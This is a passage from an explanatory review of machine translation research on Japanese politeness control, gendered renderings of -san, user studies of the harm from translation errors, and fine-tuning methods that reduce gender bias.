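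Feely and colleagues applied the method to Japanese with three tags, using between 330,000 and 23.8 million sentence pairs. With the right tag, F1 was at least 0.91 in 11 of the 12 combinations of level and training text. The exception was 0.74 for the highest level in the Kyoto articles, although they write that F1 was above 0.9 in all cases. BLEU rose by between 0.3 and 1.5 points, so controlling politeness did not lower overall quality. They also tried changing the verb endings of finished translations by rule, but this worked less well and could not produce respectful or humble forms.

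The scores are probably too favourable. Feely and colleagues took each tag from the human translation, which a real user would not have. The same software chose the tags and judged the output, so any systematic mistake in how it classifies politeness would go unnoticed. When a linguist labelled 150 sentences as a check, the software put about a quarter of the plain ones at a higher level. One likely reason is that its word list counts the plain negative *nai* as polite, although the paper elsewhere calls it informal.

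Feely and colleagues combine respectful and humble forms under one tag, which doesn't specify which of the two to use. With this tag, which marks the highest level, their model translated a sentence about King Arthur's knights fighting a killer rabbit with the humble *itashimasu*. A humble verb normally suggests that the knights belong to the speaker's own group, and nothing in the English implies this, though Feely and colleagues consider the translation as adequate as the plain and polite versions. "Did you read it?" would need a respectful verb to raise the client, but the same tag would also allow a humble one, which would lower them.

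### A thousand hand-made examples

Feely and colleagues had software label whole training collections. Nădejde and colleagues, at Amazon, instead took a finished model and trained it further on a small set of careful examples. Professional translators wrote a polite Japanese version of each English passage, then changed only what was necessary to make it plain. The Japanese part of the data has 1,000 passages for training and 600 for testing, while the other languages have 400 for training. (The paper calls the polite level "formal". It offers some respectful and humble versions as well, but the experiments don't use them.)

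The Japanese training set is larger because it covers passages where the level depends on "I" as well as passages where it depends on "you". Japanese also marks the level mainly on verbs, which made up 83% of the level-marking tokens in the polite training translations. None of those tokens were pronouns. In German, 65% were pronouns, and a model can handle many cases by learning a few of them.

The model had already been trained on 10 million English-Japanese pairs. After the extra training, it produced the requested level in about 85% of the chat and phone passages, for both polite and plain Japanese. In customer-service passages, which were not in the training data, it did so 69% of the time for polite Japanese and 83% for plain. BLEU on ordinary text stayed the same or rose by half a point. When the team labeled the examples automatically with word lists, accuracy was about 50%, no better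 than guessing, even with 10,000 different passages.

These accuracy figures cover only some of the output. The scoring software counts a translation as polite if it contains a phrase from the polite version and none from the plain one, and as plain if the reverse is true. It excludes all other translations. Compared with human labels for Japanese, its precision was 0.70 and its recall 0.49, the worst of the six languages.

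People also judged the model on new kinds of text, with mixed results. For comments from the discussion site Reddit, where the team requested plain Japanese, the share at the right politeness level rose from 13.0% with the original model to 80.5%. For customer-service dialogues, where the team requested polite Japanese, the share fell from 82.1% to 69.1%, although the average quality rating rose by 6.4%.

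The competition at IWSLT, a conference on spoken language translation, used the same data. Amazon's Alexa AI and the University of Maryland each entered a system for Japanese. Both systems scored between 86% and 89% for polite output and above 97% for plain. Professional translators checked 300 passages at each level and found the requested level in about 91% of one system's output and 83% of the other's.

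Translation quality differed much more. On news text, the Alexa system scored 19.4 on BLEU, above the organisers' baseline of 17.9, but the Maryland system scored 11.6. Maryland used one multilingual model for all its languages, so its low score probably comes more from that model than from the control of politeness. The following year's competition, IWSLT's *Formality track*, covered Korean, Vietnamese, Portuguese and Russian, but not Japanese.

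### Earlier turns in a business dialogue

A tag works only if someone knows the right level and remembers to request it. A system might instead infer the speakers' relationship from the rest of the conversation. Honda, Fernandes and Zerva (2023), in *Context-aware Neural Machine Translation for English-Japanese Business Scene Dialogues*, tried this with mBART on dialogues written by bilingual scriptwriters. They trained on 20,000 sentences from 670 scenes and tested on 2,120 sentences from 69 scenes.

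The researchers gave the model up to four earlier English sentences. Some versions also had a tag showing whether the speaker had changed or the type of scene, such as a phone call, a meeting or a presentation. Simply adding the earlier sentences made the translations worse. The researchers removed this loss in quality by letting the model use the earlier sentences to represent the current one, but not directly while writing the Japanese.

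| Information given to the model | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Current sentence only | 26.04 | 0.725 |
| Current sentence and scene | 26.19 | 0.726 |
| Four earlier sentences | 26.09 | 0.727 |
| Two earlier sentences, speaker changes and scene | 26.41 | 0.740 |

COMET is a score from a neural network trained to imitate human ratings. The best combination improved both measures only slightly. COMET fell to between 0.70 and 0.72 when Honda and colleagues supplied human translations of the earlier sentences, even though these show the politeness level already in use in the Japanese.

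They also tested honorific speech separately, comparing the probability of each correct honorific word with and without the earlier English sentences. The average log ratio was 0.05 to 0.07. If these are natural logarithms, the context made the correct word about 5% to 7% more probable. An increase that small would change the output only where two forms were already close in probability. The word list also included everyday endings such as *desu* and *masu*, which are so frequent that they probably dominate the average.

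Honda and colleagues found that context helped most with the humble verb *ukagau*. In their example, a speaker named Takada promises to visit the listener's office at 5 p.m. the next day. Without context, the model's translation meant something like "Tomorrow at 5 p.m., my name is Takada". With two earlier sentences, it correctly used *ukagau* for the visit. But the verb in the first version, *mōshimasu*, is also humble, so the context corrected the meaning, not the level of politeness.

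A business scene label is also a rather weak clue, because a manager and a trainee in the same meeting should use different levels of politeness with each other. The speaker tag shows only that the speaker has changed, not who is speaking or which of the two is senior.

### Describing the situation to an LLM

LLM users can describe the relation in ordinary words. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) tested this on the CoCoA-MT passages with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

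Without instructions about politeness, the model used both polite and plain Japanese. Of the translations that the scoring software could classify, 70% were polite for customer-service passages, 37% for written chat and 27% for phone calls; the rest were plain. Something in the English, perhaps the topic or phrasing, evidently affected the choice.

The researchers then requested each politeness level in different ways. When the instructions named the level, the audience and the subject, 79.4% of the classified Japanese output had the right level, compared with 50% for guessing. When the instructions described the social situation without naming a level, the figure was slightly higher, at 84.8%. Such descriptions averaged 93.1% across eight languages, with Japanese scoring lowest.

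The wording of the description matters because customs differ. Merx and colleagues first tried to get polite language by describing a public discussion forum and two people who had just met. The model used polite Japanese in 72.3% of cases but polite German in only 7.4%, since Germans often use *du* with strangers online. The team then replaced the forum with a professional conference, and the 84.8% comes from this revised test. A user who describes the setting can therefore rely on the model for some knowledge of local customs, but may get an unexpected level of politeness if the description is vague.

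The software could classify only 39% of the Japanese passages in this part of the study, compared with 59% to 81% for the other languages. The accuracy of the remaining 61% is unknown, and those passages may well include the sentences with the most unusual verb forms.

In a broader test, Merx and colleagues had another LLM rate from 0 to 100 how well translations suited their purpose. Instructions raised the scores for Japanese and Arabic by 20 to 28 points, more than for languages with simpler politeness systems. Native speakers checked the LLM's ratings in five languages, not including Japanese.

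It is less clear whether instructions reduce accuracy. Ratings for preserving the meaning rose slightly in French and Khmer when the judge was shown the instruction, but fell by 2.3 and 3.4 points when it wasn't. A judge without the instruction may mark a deliberate change of tone as an error, so the lower ratings don't establish that accuracy fell.

Surrounding text alone helped less than a description, as one might expect from the business dialogues. In French, Indonesian and Ukrainian, giving Gemma 3 the surrounding text lowered its suitability scores. When the model first used that text to write a short description of the purpose, then translated with the description, it recovered 74% of the benefit of carefully prepared instructions. The same two steps might work for a Japanese business email, but these experiments did not include one or test any of the leading commercial models, which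 are considerably stronger than Gemma 3.

### Endings that suggest a woman or a man

Even in the plain form, the sentence ending can vary. *Yonda?* suits almost anyone, *yonda no?* sounds softer, and *yonda no ka?* sounds rougher and more like a male character in a novel. Japanese has many such conventions, mainly in fiction, in which pronouns and sentence endings suggest a character's gender, age, region or social position. They draw on stereotypes that readers already know. The linguist Satoshi Kinsui named these conventions *yakuwarigo*, or "role language", in 2003.

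Kiyohara, in *Suggesting a Language-Specific Gender Perspective for AI Translation Research* (January 2026), gives an example from Hitomi Kanehara's novel *Autofiction*. The narrator suspects that another woman spilled champagne on purpose so that she could wipe the narrator's husband's knee. In the original, the narrator shows her anger with the rough *omae* ("you") and *daro* ("right?"), both associated with men. David Karashima's English translation is just as confrontational. When DeepL translated that English back into Japanese, it used soft, feminine endings, including *wa* after the accusation about the champagne and *ne* after the remark about the knee.

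This is one passage, and Kiyohara gives no date for the translation. Comparing DeepL's output with the novel is also not quite a fair test, because DeepL received only the English, which has no equivalent of *omae*, and could have recovered the original wording only by luck. The mismatch in tone is still a fair criticism, because DeepL kept "you bitch" from the English but used soft endings that do not suit it.

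The only obvious hint about the narrator's gender is the phrase "my husband". DeepL may have associated the phrase with a woman, and then a woman with feminine endings, both of which would be stereotyped steps. It may equally use such endings often in first-person fiction. Translating the passage again with "my wife", and preferably doing the same with a few dozen other passages, would help to separate these explanations.

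Research on real conversation makes the soft endings look even less natural. Kiyohara cites work by Shigeko Okamoto and Shie Satō (1992) and by Hiroko Furukawa (2024) reporting that real Japanese women use gendered forms less than fictional women do, and that they switch between feminine and masculine styles depending on what they want to achieve. Kanehara's narrator, who uses rough forms to express frustration, fits that description better than DeepL's version of her does.

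Human translators follow the convention too. The linguist Momoko Nakamura has argued that they give foreign heroines a feminine style that would sound unnatural in real life, and that this helps keep the stereotype going. If a model's training text contains many such novels and subtitles, its feminine endings may accurately imitate what translators write. Some clients may want these endings, for instance in a comic fantasy, but they would be a poor choice for a witness statement or an interview with a scientist.

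The politeness tests would not detect any of this. Nădejde and colleagues supplied separate feminine and masculine translations where the other five languages required them, but not for Japanese, which has no grammatical gender. A system could therefore produce the plain form whenever a user requested it and still make every woman's speech sound dated, like dialogue from an old novel.

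## What the errors cost people: user studies and surveys

It is hard to say how much calling a woman "Mr. Tanaka" harms her. Most researchers who study gender in machine translation count errors in the output and assume that the errors harm people. For *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) searched the main archive of papers on language technology and found 105 on this subject. Only 24 of them relied on people to assess the problem, and in 18 of those, people judged the software's output. Few researchers asked people how the errors affected them or observed the effects.

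### Misrepresentation and worse service

Researchers usually name two kinds of harm. Representational harm means giving a false or demeaning picture of a group, for example by making every doctor a man. Allocative harm means that some people get fewer resources or opportunities, or worse service. *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2025) lists the under-representation of women and non-binary people as an example of representational harm, and the extra work for women who must correct translations as an example of allocative harm.

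If machine translation turns -san into "Mr." in a company's reports, a reader might conclude that the company employs almost no women, and each woman named in the reports would have to get her title corrected.

The evidence for representational harm is mostly indirect. Dawkins and colleagues tested 21 systems on translation from English into Icelandic, Czech and Spanish, and most defaulted to the masculine when the English left gender open. This result describes the systems' output, but measuring the harm would require showing that the translations change how readers think about women.

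Definitions of allocative harm vary in strictness. *From data to discrimination*, an article on a European Commission website by three master's students, Murat, Desforges and Duhamel, quotes one that requires people to lose access to "important opportunities or resources". A few minutes of extra editing would hardly meet that definition, though users who have to do it get a worse service.

### The time and money it takes to correct a translation

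Savoldi and colleagues measured the difference in service by timing people as they corrected machine output, which translators call post-editing. They had in mind a woman who translates her own biography and finds it full of masculine words. They used Google Translate to translate English sentences into Italian, Spanish and German. The 88 participants were professional translators, apart from 14 Italian high-school students.

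The instructions specified whether each person should be feminine or masculine. Each set had 250 sentences for each gender, and no participant edited the same sentence for both genders. The table gives the total time for each set and the number of sentences that needed changes.

| English text and editors | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Changed, feminine | Changed, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
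| Biographies, gender stated; Italian, professionals | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 142 | 83 |
| Talks, speaker's gender open; Italian, professionals | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 226 | 58 |
| Biographies, gender open; Italian, professionals | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 243 | 70 |
| Biographies, gender open; Spanish, professionals | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 242 | 93 |
| Biographies, gender open; German, professionals | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 228 | 40 |
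| Biographies, gender open; Italian, students | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 242 | 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took a little over twice as long as the masculine ones and needed about 12.7 edits per 100 words, compared with 4.0. The paper's summary gives four times as many edits, but its averages work out to about three times as many. Even when the English used "she", the feminine version took 36% longer than the masculine version of a sentence with "he".

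These ratios probably exaggerate the difference, because the researchers counted an unchanged sentence as taking no time. Someone still had to read it to see that it was correct, and most of the unchanged sentences were masculine. The students' ratio was especially high, at more than four to one, because the students mostly corrected gender and ignored other faults, so their masculine versions took very little time. Their extra time was just over an hour and a half, almost the same as the professionals' on the same text.

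Savoldi and colleagues also estimated the cost in money, using typical prices for translation into Italian. An agency that sets its price by the amount of editing would charge €202.63 for about 5,600 words in the feminine and €177.30 in the masculine, a difference of 14%. The difference arises because the price list they used has a higher rate from 10 edits per 100 words, and the feminine versions averaged 10.9. One edit fewer per 100 words would have removed it. If the agency pays a flat rate per word, the customer pays the same for both and the translator does the extra work unpaid.

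Automatic scores were a poor guide to this effort, so developers can't rely on them to estimate the extra work for users. Across sentences, the difference in BLEU between the feminine and masculine versions correlated only weakly with the difference in the number of edits (−0.19) and in editing time (−0.18).

We also can't tell from the study how long it takes to correct "Mr. Tanaka", and Savoldi and colleagues warn against applying it to languages that mark gender differently. The typing would probably take less time in English, because a sentence about Tanaka may have only a title and a pronoun, while the Italian biographies with open gender had about 2.4 gendered words per sentence. But the participants already knew each person's gender, and an editor working from a Japanese document may have to write to Tanaka's company and ask.

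### People who are neither "he" nor "she"

Savoldi and colleagues left out neutral and non-binary forms because participants' unfamiliarity with them would have affected the times. *Faster, but not less demanding* (2025) compares post-editing with translation from scratch for texts that need such forms. Post-editing saved time but was just as demanding.

The software often gets these forms wrong. *What about em?* (Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues, 2023) tested Google Translate, Microsoft's Bing and DeepL on "they" and on neopronouns, which are newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ey". Native speakers checked the translations of 164 English sentences into Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian (DeepL did not offer Farsi). Only half of the Italian translations of sentences with "they" were grammatical. The systems copied "xe" and "ey" unchanged in roughly 58% of cases. When they translated them,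 they used a gendered pronoun 56% of the time.

A smaller test in the other direction is closer to the problem of -san, because it involved translating a gender-neutral Danish pronoun, *hen*, into English. The three services never used "they", although it was an available translation, and wrote "he" in about 72% of cases. That percentage is rough, because the test had only 48 Danish sentences, divided among three pronouns. *Hen* also differs from -san in that it is often a deliberate choice, so "he" can override something the writer meant to convey. Japanese speakers use -san for almost everyone, so "Mr." adds a gender the writer never mentioned.

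Lauscher and colleagues then asked people how software should translate their own or their friends' pronouns. They recruited through queer organisations, and 44 people took part in the main survey, although the figure in the paper's introduction is 49. Respondents could choose more than one of four policies: avoid pronouns, copy the original pronoun, use a pronoun in the target language that matches the person's identity, or list several. The matching pronoun was the most popular, but there was no consensus, and many preferred options that didn't indicate gender. Lauscher and colleagues recommend letting users set their own preference where possible.

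None of the respondents gave Japanese as a native language, and the survey covered what people wanted, not how much a wrong pronoun hurts them. The paper cites a 2021 survey in which queer respondents considered translation the language technology with the most potential for harm. That result is important evidence of what people fear, but it doesn't measure how often the harm happens or how serious it is.

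### Who can spot the error?

A user can correct a wrong title only after noticing it. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington noticed translation errors. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find a lost item. They read four short Spanish messages with English translations, judged each translation, and chose which of two pictures matched the message.

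Two of the four translations were wrong. In one, a message meaning that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages became "Write letters and signs of many languages". The 36 visitors with good Spanish noticed all types of error. The 353 with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed changes of meaning. The 63 with no Spanish noticed neither, even though English speakers in an earlier check had spotted the clumsy wording. People without good Spanish chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading, but errors did not significantly affect their confidence.

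The researchers designed these errors for the test, and none involved gender. But "Mr. Tanaka is a doctor" is good English, so it resembles the errors that people with little or no Spanish missed. English speakers would probably find Japanese harder to check than Spanish, which shares an alphabet and many words with English.

Knowing Japanese only partly solves this. A bilingual reader can see that the software added "Mr." but can't tell whether Tanaka is a man. Tanaka's colleagues know, but they may never read the English. Tanaka may not find out about the "Mr." until a reply uses it.

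The closest recent study of audience reactions is about Dutch subtitles. In *Dutch audience perceptions of human and machine-translated pronouns for non-binary referent in subtitles*, Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem (2026) showed people a 90-second clip from the Netflix series *Sex Education* in which a mother talks about her non-binary child, Cal. Two versions of the subtitles used pronouns chosen by human translators, *die* in one and *hen* in the other. The third used the machine's choice, *ze* with a plural verb, which wrongly suggests several people.

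Of the 17 viewers who saw the machine's version and remembered the English pronoun, seven could not recall the Dutch one. Among those who did recall what they had seen, the three versions received similar ratings, with no statistically significant difference. The sample may have been too small to show one, since it included 46 people, only ten of whom had seen the machine's version. It also excluded anyone who had forgotten the Dutch pronoun, and these viewers were the least likely to have noticed a problem. When the researchers asked about the pronouns in general, participants rated the plural clearly lowest.

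Viewers rated whether the subtitles respected Cal's identity, but the study did not measure their opinion of Cal. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown readers a translation that gets a person's gender wrong and then measured what they think of that person. Experiments outside translation have found that masculine words meant to include everyone often make readers picture men. "Mr." is less ambiguous than those words, so readers of "Mr. Tanaka" presumably believe that Tanaka is a man. Nobody seems to have tested whether that belief changes how they treat Tanaka.

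### Automatic translation on X

In late March 2026, the social network X introduced automatic translation for its Japanese users, using the AI model Grok. Unseen Japan's *Japanese Social Media Auto-Translation* reports that Japanese posts began to appear in English for readers abroad. Previously, readers had to press a "Translate" button, which reminded them that they were about to read a machine translation. Now many may not realise that they are reading one.

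A manga artist's post about meeting American soldiers at a barbecue restaurant received about 24 million views, and former US service members replied with their own memories. Such exchanges are valuable and would have been unlikely under the old system. But a translation mistake in a post like that would also reach millions of people, most of whom couldn't check it.

When Grok translates Japanese posts, it has to infer the subjects they leave out. Unseen Japan gives the example of a post that says only "Finally did it". The article also quotes complaints that the software invents meanings, including one from the novelist Yuu Kamiya that got about 84,000 likes. It gives no example of -san becoming "Mr." and no error rate. Social Media Today reports that X replaced Google Translate with Grok as its main translator, so audits of Google Translate can't supply the missing evidence.

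A well-publicised complaint about X's translations concerned names rather than gender. *Lost in translation?* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Japan's trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, posted in October that he had met Tarique Rahman, the prime minister of Bangladesh. The English version instead named Sheikh Hasina, whom an uprising had removed in 2024. Translations of two other posts also misidentified the people he had met. On November 6, Akazawa told reporters that Bangladeshis might think he didn't know who their prime minister was, and he appealed to X to fix the tool.

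Akazawa's case shows that translation errors can harm the people they misrepresent, since readers could easily have blamed him for words he did not write. A minister can point out a mistake to reporters, but an office worker who is wrongly called "Mr. Tanaka" in the translation of a stranger's post may never know about it.

### Is a wrong title just a small slip?

A wrong "Mr." in one email, read by someone who knows Tanaka, probably does little harm. Changing it to "Ms." takes a moment, and if the mistake gets through, most readers would probably forgive it in a translated email, and Tanaka can mention it in the next reply. Savoldi and colleagues found that correcting a sentence into the feminine took 11 to 24 seconds longer on average than correcting it into the masculine, and those sentences often had several words to change.

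The argument is weaker for longer documents and for text that nobody checks. Over 250 sentences, the same seconds added up to between 47 and 102 minutes, and almost all the extra work came from people who needed feminine forms. The museum study suggests that many readers would not notice a mistake that reads fluently. On X, no editor sees the translation before the reader does, so even a mistake that is easy to correct can remain indefinitely.

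That still doesn't show that an uncorrected "Mr." does serious damage. It could plausibly cause embarrassment at a first meeting, reveal that a company didn't check whom it was writing to, or conceal how many women work in a department, but none of the studies here measured these effects.

No published study appears to have timed people correcting "Mr." and "he" in translations from Japanese, or tested whether English readers notice the added title. No survey seems to have asked Japanese people how they want -san translated, or how much they mind a wrong title. *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,523 people about software that guesses users' gender for advertising, a related problem that does not involve translation. Politeness errors in translations into Japanese are just as poorly covered, so nobody knows how often a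 casual verb in a translated email offends a Japanese client.

A useful and inexpensive first experiment would give English readers the same translated email with "Mr. Tanaka", "Ms. Tanaka" or "Tanaka-san", then ask what gender Tanaka is, how sure they are, and whether the original specified it. A second group could rate Tanaka's competence or write a reply. The results would show whether readers mistake the software's guess for a fact, and whether it changes how they treat the person.

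## Retraining on targeted data

If a model writes "Mr." because its training text did, better training text should reduce the error. Better data has produced some of the largest improvements on record, mostly in sentences that make the person's gender clear. Many researchers once expected a fix of this kind to solve the problem, but Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 100 studies in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* and concluded that there is no simple technical solution.

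A developer can train a new model from scratch on improved text, which is expensive, or fine-tune an existing one. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller set of examples and can take minutes.

### Tags for the speaker's gender

One early method labels each sentence with the speaker's gender and leaves the wording unchanged. In *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019) used debates from the European Parliament, whose records name each speaker. They put MALE or FEMALE in front of every English sentence, much as other researchers had done with politeness tags, and trained models for ten target languages with and without the tags.

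With the tag, the French model correctly produced *heureuse* ("happy") for a woman, while the untagged model produced the masculine *heureux*. BLEU rose from 37.8 to 39.3 in French and by about 0.3 points in Italian and Danish, but fell by 0.5 in Finnish. The changes in the other six languages were not statistically significant.

Gender endings probably account for only part of the French gain, because it was almost as large for men's sentences (1.1 points) as for women's (1.2). Vanmassenhove and her colleagues noticed that the tagged model also chose different words. In their French data, *crois* ("believe") ranked higher among men's words than among women's, while the less assertive *pense* ("think") ranked about the same for both. They see a benefit in preserving such differences, but a model that learns them could also make a particular woman sound less certain than she was.

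A similar signal can work without retraining. *Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) added a short phrase to each sentence before sending it to Google Translate. On the same French test, BLEU rose from 39.0 to 40.0 for women and from 39.3 to 40.0 for men.

A speaker tag gives the speaker's gender, but -san refers to someone else, since people don't add it to their own names. *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It* (2020) argues that one tag per sentence also gives too little control when the sentence mentions several people. Tanaka would need a separate tag, which can't be written correctly if nobody knows Tanaka's gender.

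### Balanced text and swapped sentences

Another approach is to even out the numbers of women and men in the training text. The survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes how Costa-jussà and de Jorge fine-tuned a model on natural, gender-balanced sentences from Wikipedia, mixed with general text to keep it from getting worse at translating other things. Accuracy on WinoMT, the challenge set of sentences about two people with jobs, improved by 10% where the person's gender fitted the stereotype for the job, but much less where it went against the stereotype.

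A model can favor masculine translations even when its training data is nearly balanced by gender. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, trained a Spanish model on United Nations documents in which English sentences with masculine words outnumbered those with feminine words by only 1.1 to 1. On WinoMT, the model still produced more than six masculine translations for every feminine one. Much of the feminine vocabulary came from phrases such as "violence against women" and "empower women", from which the model could learn nothing about women as doctors or mechanics.

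Gender-swapping is another way to try to balance men and women across jobs. For each sentence about a man, the developer adds a copy about a woman, and vice versa. This is fairly easy in English, but in German or Spanish the articles, nouns and adjectives have to change too. Saunders and Byrne swapped the English words and had their original model translate the result.

The improvement was small and inconsistent. WinoMT accuracy rose from 60.1% to 64.0% in German and from 49.6% to 52.8% in Spanish, but fell from 51.3% to 48.3% in Hebrew. Fine-tuning on the same gendered sentences without any swapping gave 60.7%, 53.0% and 53.6%, so the swapped copies did not help in two of the three languages. One likely reason is that the original model, which defaults to masculine forms, had translated the swapped sentences.

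### Saunders and Byrne's 388 sentences

A tiny set of hand-checked sentences worked far better. Saunders and Byrne used one template to write two sentences for each of 194 occupations, such as "The engineer finished his work" and "The engineer finished her work". They translated the 388 sentences by machine and corrected the translations by hand. The original German model had been trained on about 17.6 million sentence pairs, and fine-tuning it on the new set took minutes on a single graphics processor.

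Accuracy rose by 14 to 19 percentage points, but general translation got worse. This is called catastrophic forgetting. As the model adjusts its internal numbers to fit the new examples, it loses some of its earlier ability. Saunders and Byrne stopped the training once BLEU on a validation set had dropped by 5%. When they continued past that point, accuracy rose further, but German BLEU fell by more than six points.

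| Model | German: accuracy / BLEU | Spanish: accuracy / BLEU | Hebrew: accuracy / BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1% / 42.7 | 49.6% / 27.8 | 51.3% / 23.8 |
| Fine-tuned, stopped early | 78.3% / 40.8 | 68.6% / 26.7 | 65.7% / 22.9 |
| Fine-tuned, full training | 85.3% / 36.5 | 72.4% / 25.3 | 72.6% / 22.5 |
| Fine-tuned, with a penalty on changes | 74.2% / 42.2 | 67.8% / 27.2 | 65.2% / 23.3 |
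| Original output, corrected by the fully trained model | 81.7% / 42.5 | 68.4% / 27.7 | 63.8% / 23.6 |

The last two rows show their two ways of limiting the damage. The first, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), changes what the training tries to minimise:

L′(θ) = L(θ) + λ ∑ F_j (θ_j − θ_j^B)²

L is the usual penalty for a poor fit to the new sentences. θ_j is one of the model's internal numbers, and θ_j^B is its value in the original model. F_j estimates how much the original model's translations depend on that number, and λ sets the strength of the whole term. The term therefore penalizes a change more heavily when the number matters for ordinary translation. With this term, the loss of BLEU shrank to about half a point, and most of the gain in accuracy remained.

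In the second method, lattice rescoring, the original model translates the sentence. Software then lists versions of that translation that differ only in gender, such as *der Arzt* and *die Ärztin* for "the doctor", and the fine-tuned model picks the most probable. Since the rest of the wording can't change, BLEU hardly changes. Saunders and Byrne also used the method on Google Translate's Spanish, raising its accuracy from 53.1% to 68.9% without access to Google's model.

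Some of the improvement came from learning the names of jobs. Saunders and Byrne tested this by removing every occupation that appears in WinoMT from the training data and substituting sentences such as "The tall woman finished her work". Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 71.2% in German and from 65.7% to 56.5% in Hebrew. These scores were still higher than those from the gender-swapped data, so the model had learned something more general than a word list.

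What the model had learned is less certain. None of the 388 sentences mentions a second person, so a model can't learn from them how to work out which of two people "she" refers to. That is the main difficulty in WinoMT.

### Microsoft's gender-swapped sentences

In *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023) of Microsoft returned to swapping but avoided translating the copies by machine. They selected short sentences from their models' training text, each with one gendered pronoun and one occupation. They swapped the English pronoun and used grammar software to change the French, Spanish or Italian to match. For example, *Le soldat allemand est très content* ("the German soldier is very happy") became *La soldate allemande est très contente*.

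This gave 413 sentence pairs for Spanish and just over 1,000 each for French and Italian. The best mixture also contained the 388 handmade sentences and a random sample of 200 or 500 pairs from the original training text.

| Target language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Largest fall in BLEU on any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 55.8% | 78.8% | 0.1 |
| French | 53.5% | 75.1% | 0.4 |
| Italian | 41.2% | 60.2% | 0.3 |

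A third way to limit forgetting, and the simplest, is to add a random sample of ordinary sentences. Retraining on the handmade set alone lowered BLEU by up to 1.2 points in French. Adding 500 ordinary sentences halved the largest loss but also lowered accuracy by six points.

The scores miss some of the remaining errors. One test sentence reads "The hairdresser shouted at the driver because she crashed the car." The original French model made both people masculine. After fine-tuning on the full mixture, it made both feminine, although nothing in the English indicates the hairdresser's gender. WinoMT scores only the driver, so it counted this as correct. Naik and colleagues often saw this pattern in all three languages and suspect that the models were copying the gender of any pronoun in the sentence. Part of the gain of roughly 20 points may therefore come from this shortcut. If an email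 mentioned Tanaka-san, Sato-san and somebody's mother, a similar model might call both Tanaka and Sato "Ms."

The same French translation later used *il*, "he", for the driver. The model had learned this mistake from the swapped data. In one training pair, "He didn't wait around for the reporter to come calling" became "She didn't wait around", but the French software changed the gender of the word for "reporter" and left *il* in place. Sentences with "he" were about three times as common as those with "she", so swapping wrongly paired "she" with *il* much more often than "he" with *elle*.

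The selection rules also excluded any English sentence with a proper noun. That made swapping safer, but it left the data with no named people. The method would need considerable changes before it could teach a model how to translate names with "san", such as Tanaka-san.

### Fine-tuning LLMs

The evidence on LLMs is more mixed. Instruction tuning made the model in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* more accurate for women and less accurate for men. The shift was largest where a person's gender went against the stereotype. Accuracy rose from 8.4% to 40.9% for women in typically male jobs and fell from 64.7% to 58.4% for men in typically female jobs. The gain outweighs the loss overall, although nobody designed the tuning data to correct gender.

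Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, designed their data to teach gender-inclusive language. Specialists in Polish rewrote texts so that masculine nouns no longer stood for everyone, and the data included 1,728 training examples of translation between Polish and English. For translation into English, the best tuned model had a BLEU score of 57.6, compared with 50.0 for the best untuned one. For translation into inclusive Polish, the best tuned model scored only 35.0, while an untuned one with guidelines and a few examples in its prompt scored 43.2. Wróblewska and Żuk attribute the lower score to a shortage of training examples, which can lead a model to memorise narrow patterns and lose skills it already had.

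Fine-tuning a model to improve general translation quality can also make gender harder to control. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (Scholz, Thulke and colleagues, September 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a million Spanish-English pairs. Its translations improved slightly, but it largely stopped following instructions about gender. In the test, each instruction calls for the gender opposite to the one in the source, so a model that ignores it fails. Accuracy on this test dropped by more than 30 points, to 17.8%.

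EWC protected the model's general abilities, such as reasoning and coding, far better than ordinary fine-tuning did, but left control over gender and formality almost as poor. Mixing in 800 examples of gender instructions raised accuracy on gender to 77.9%, above the level of the original model. But the benefit depended on the wording of the prompt. With examples for both gender and formality, the average score for following instructions on gender, formality and length was 67.0 when training and test used the same prompts, but only 33.7 when the prompts differed. A model that had seen no such examples scored 32.3.

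If a company fine-tunes an LLM on its old translations, the model could also stop following an instruction to keep "-san". Scholz and colleagues did not test that case, and they list glossary rules and gender-neutral translation as open questions.

Another option is preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same request and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models: Preference Learning Fails, Supervision Succeeds* (2025) compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on a task other than translation, and reported that only fine-tuning succeeded. Preference training can greatly improve the relative probabilities without changing the output. If "Mr." starts out seven times as probable as "-san" and training reduces that to twice as probable, the software still writes "Mr." No published trial appears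 to have tested preference training on titles in translation from Japanese.

### Learning to leave gender open

The most relevant success for -san comes from Zahraei and Emami, who fine-tuned mBART-50 to translate into English from languages with gender-neutral pronouns. Some training examples contained a clue that showed whom the pronoun meant. In the rest, the English translation used "one" instead of "he" or "she". The researchers expanded the 1,810 training items, each about two people with given names, to 5,430 by varying the order and punctuation.

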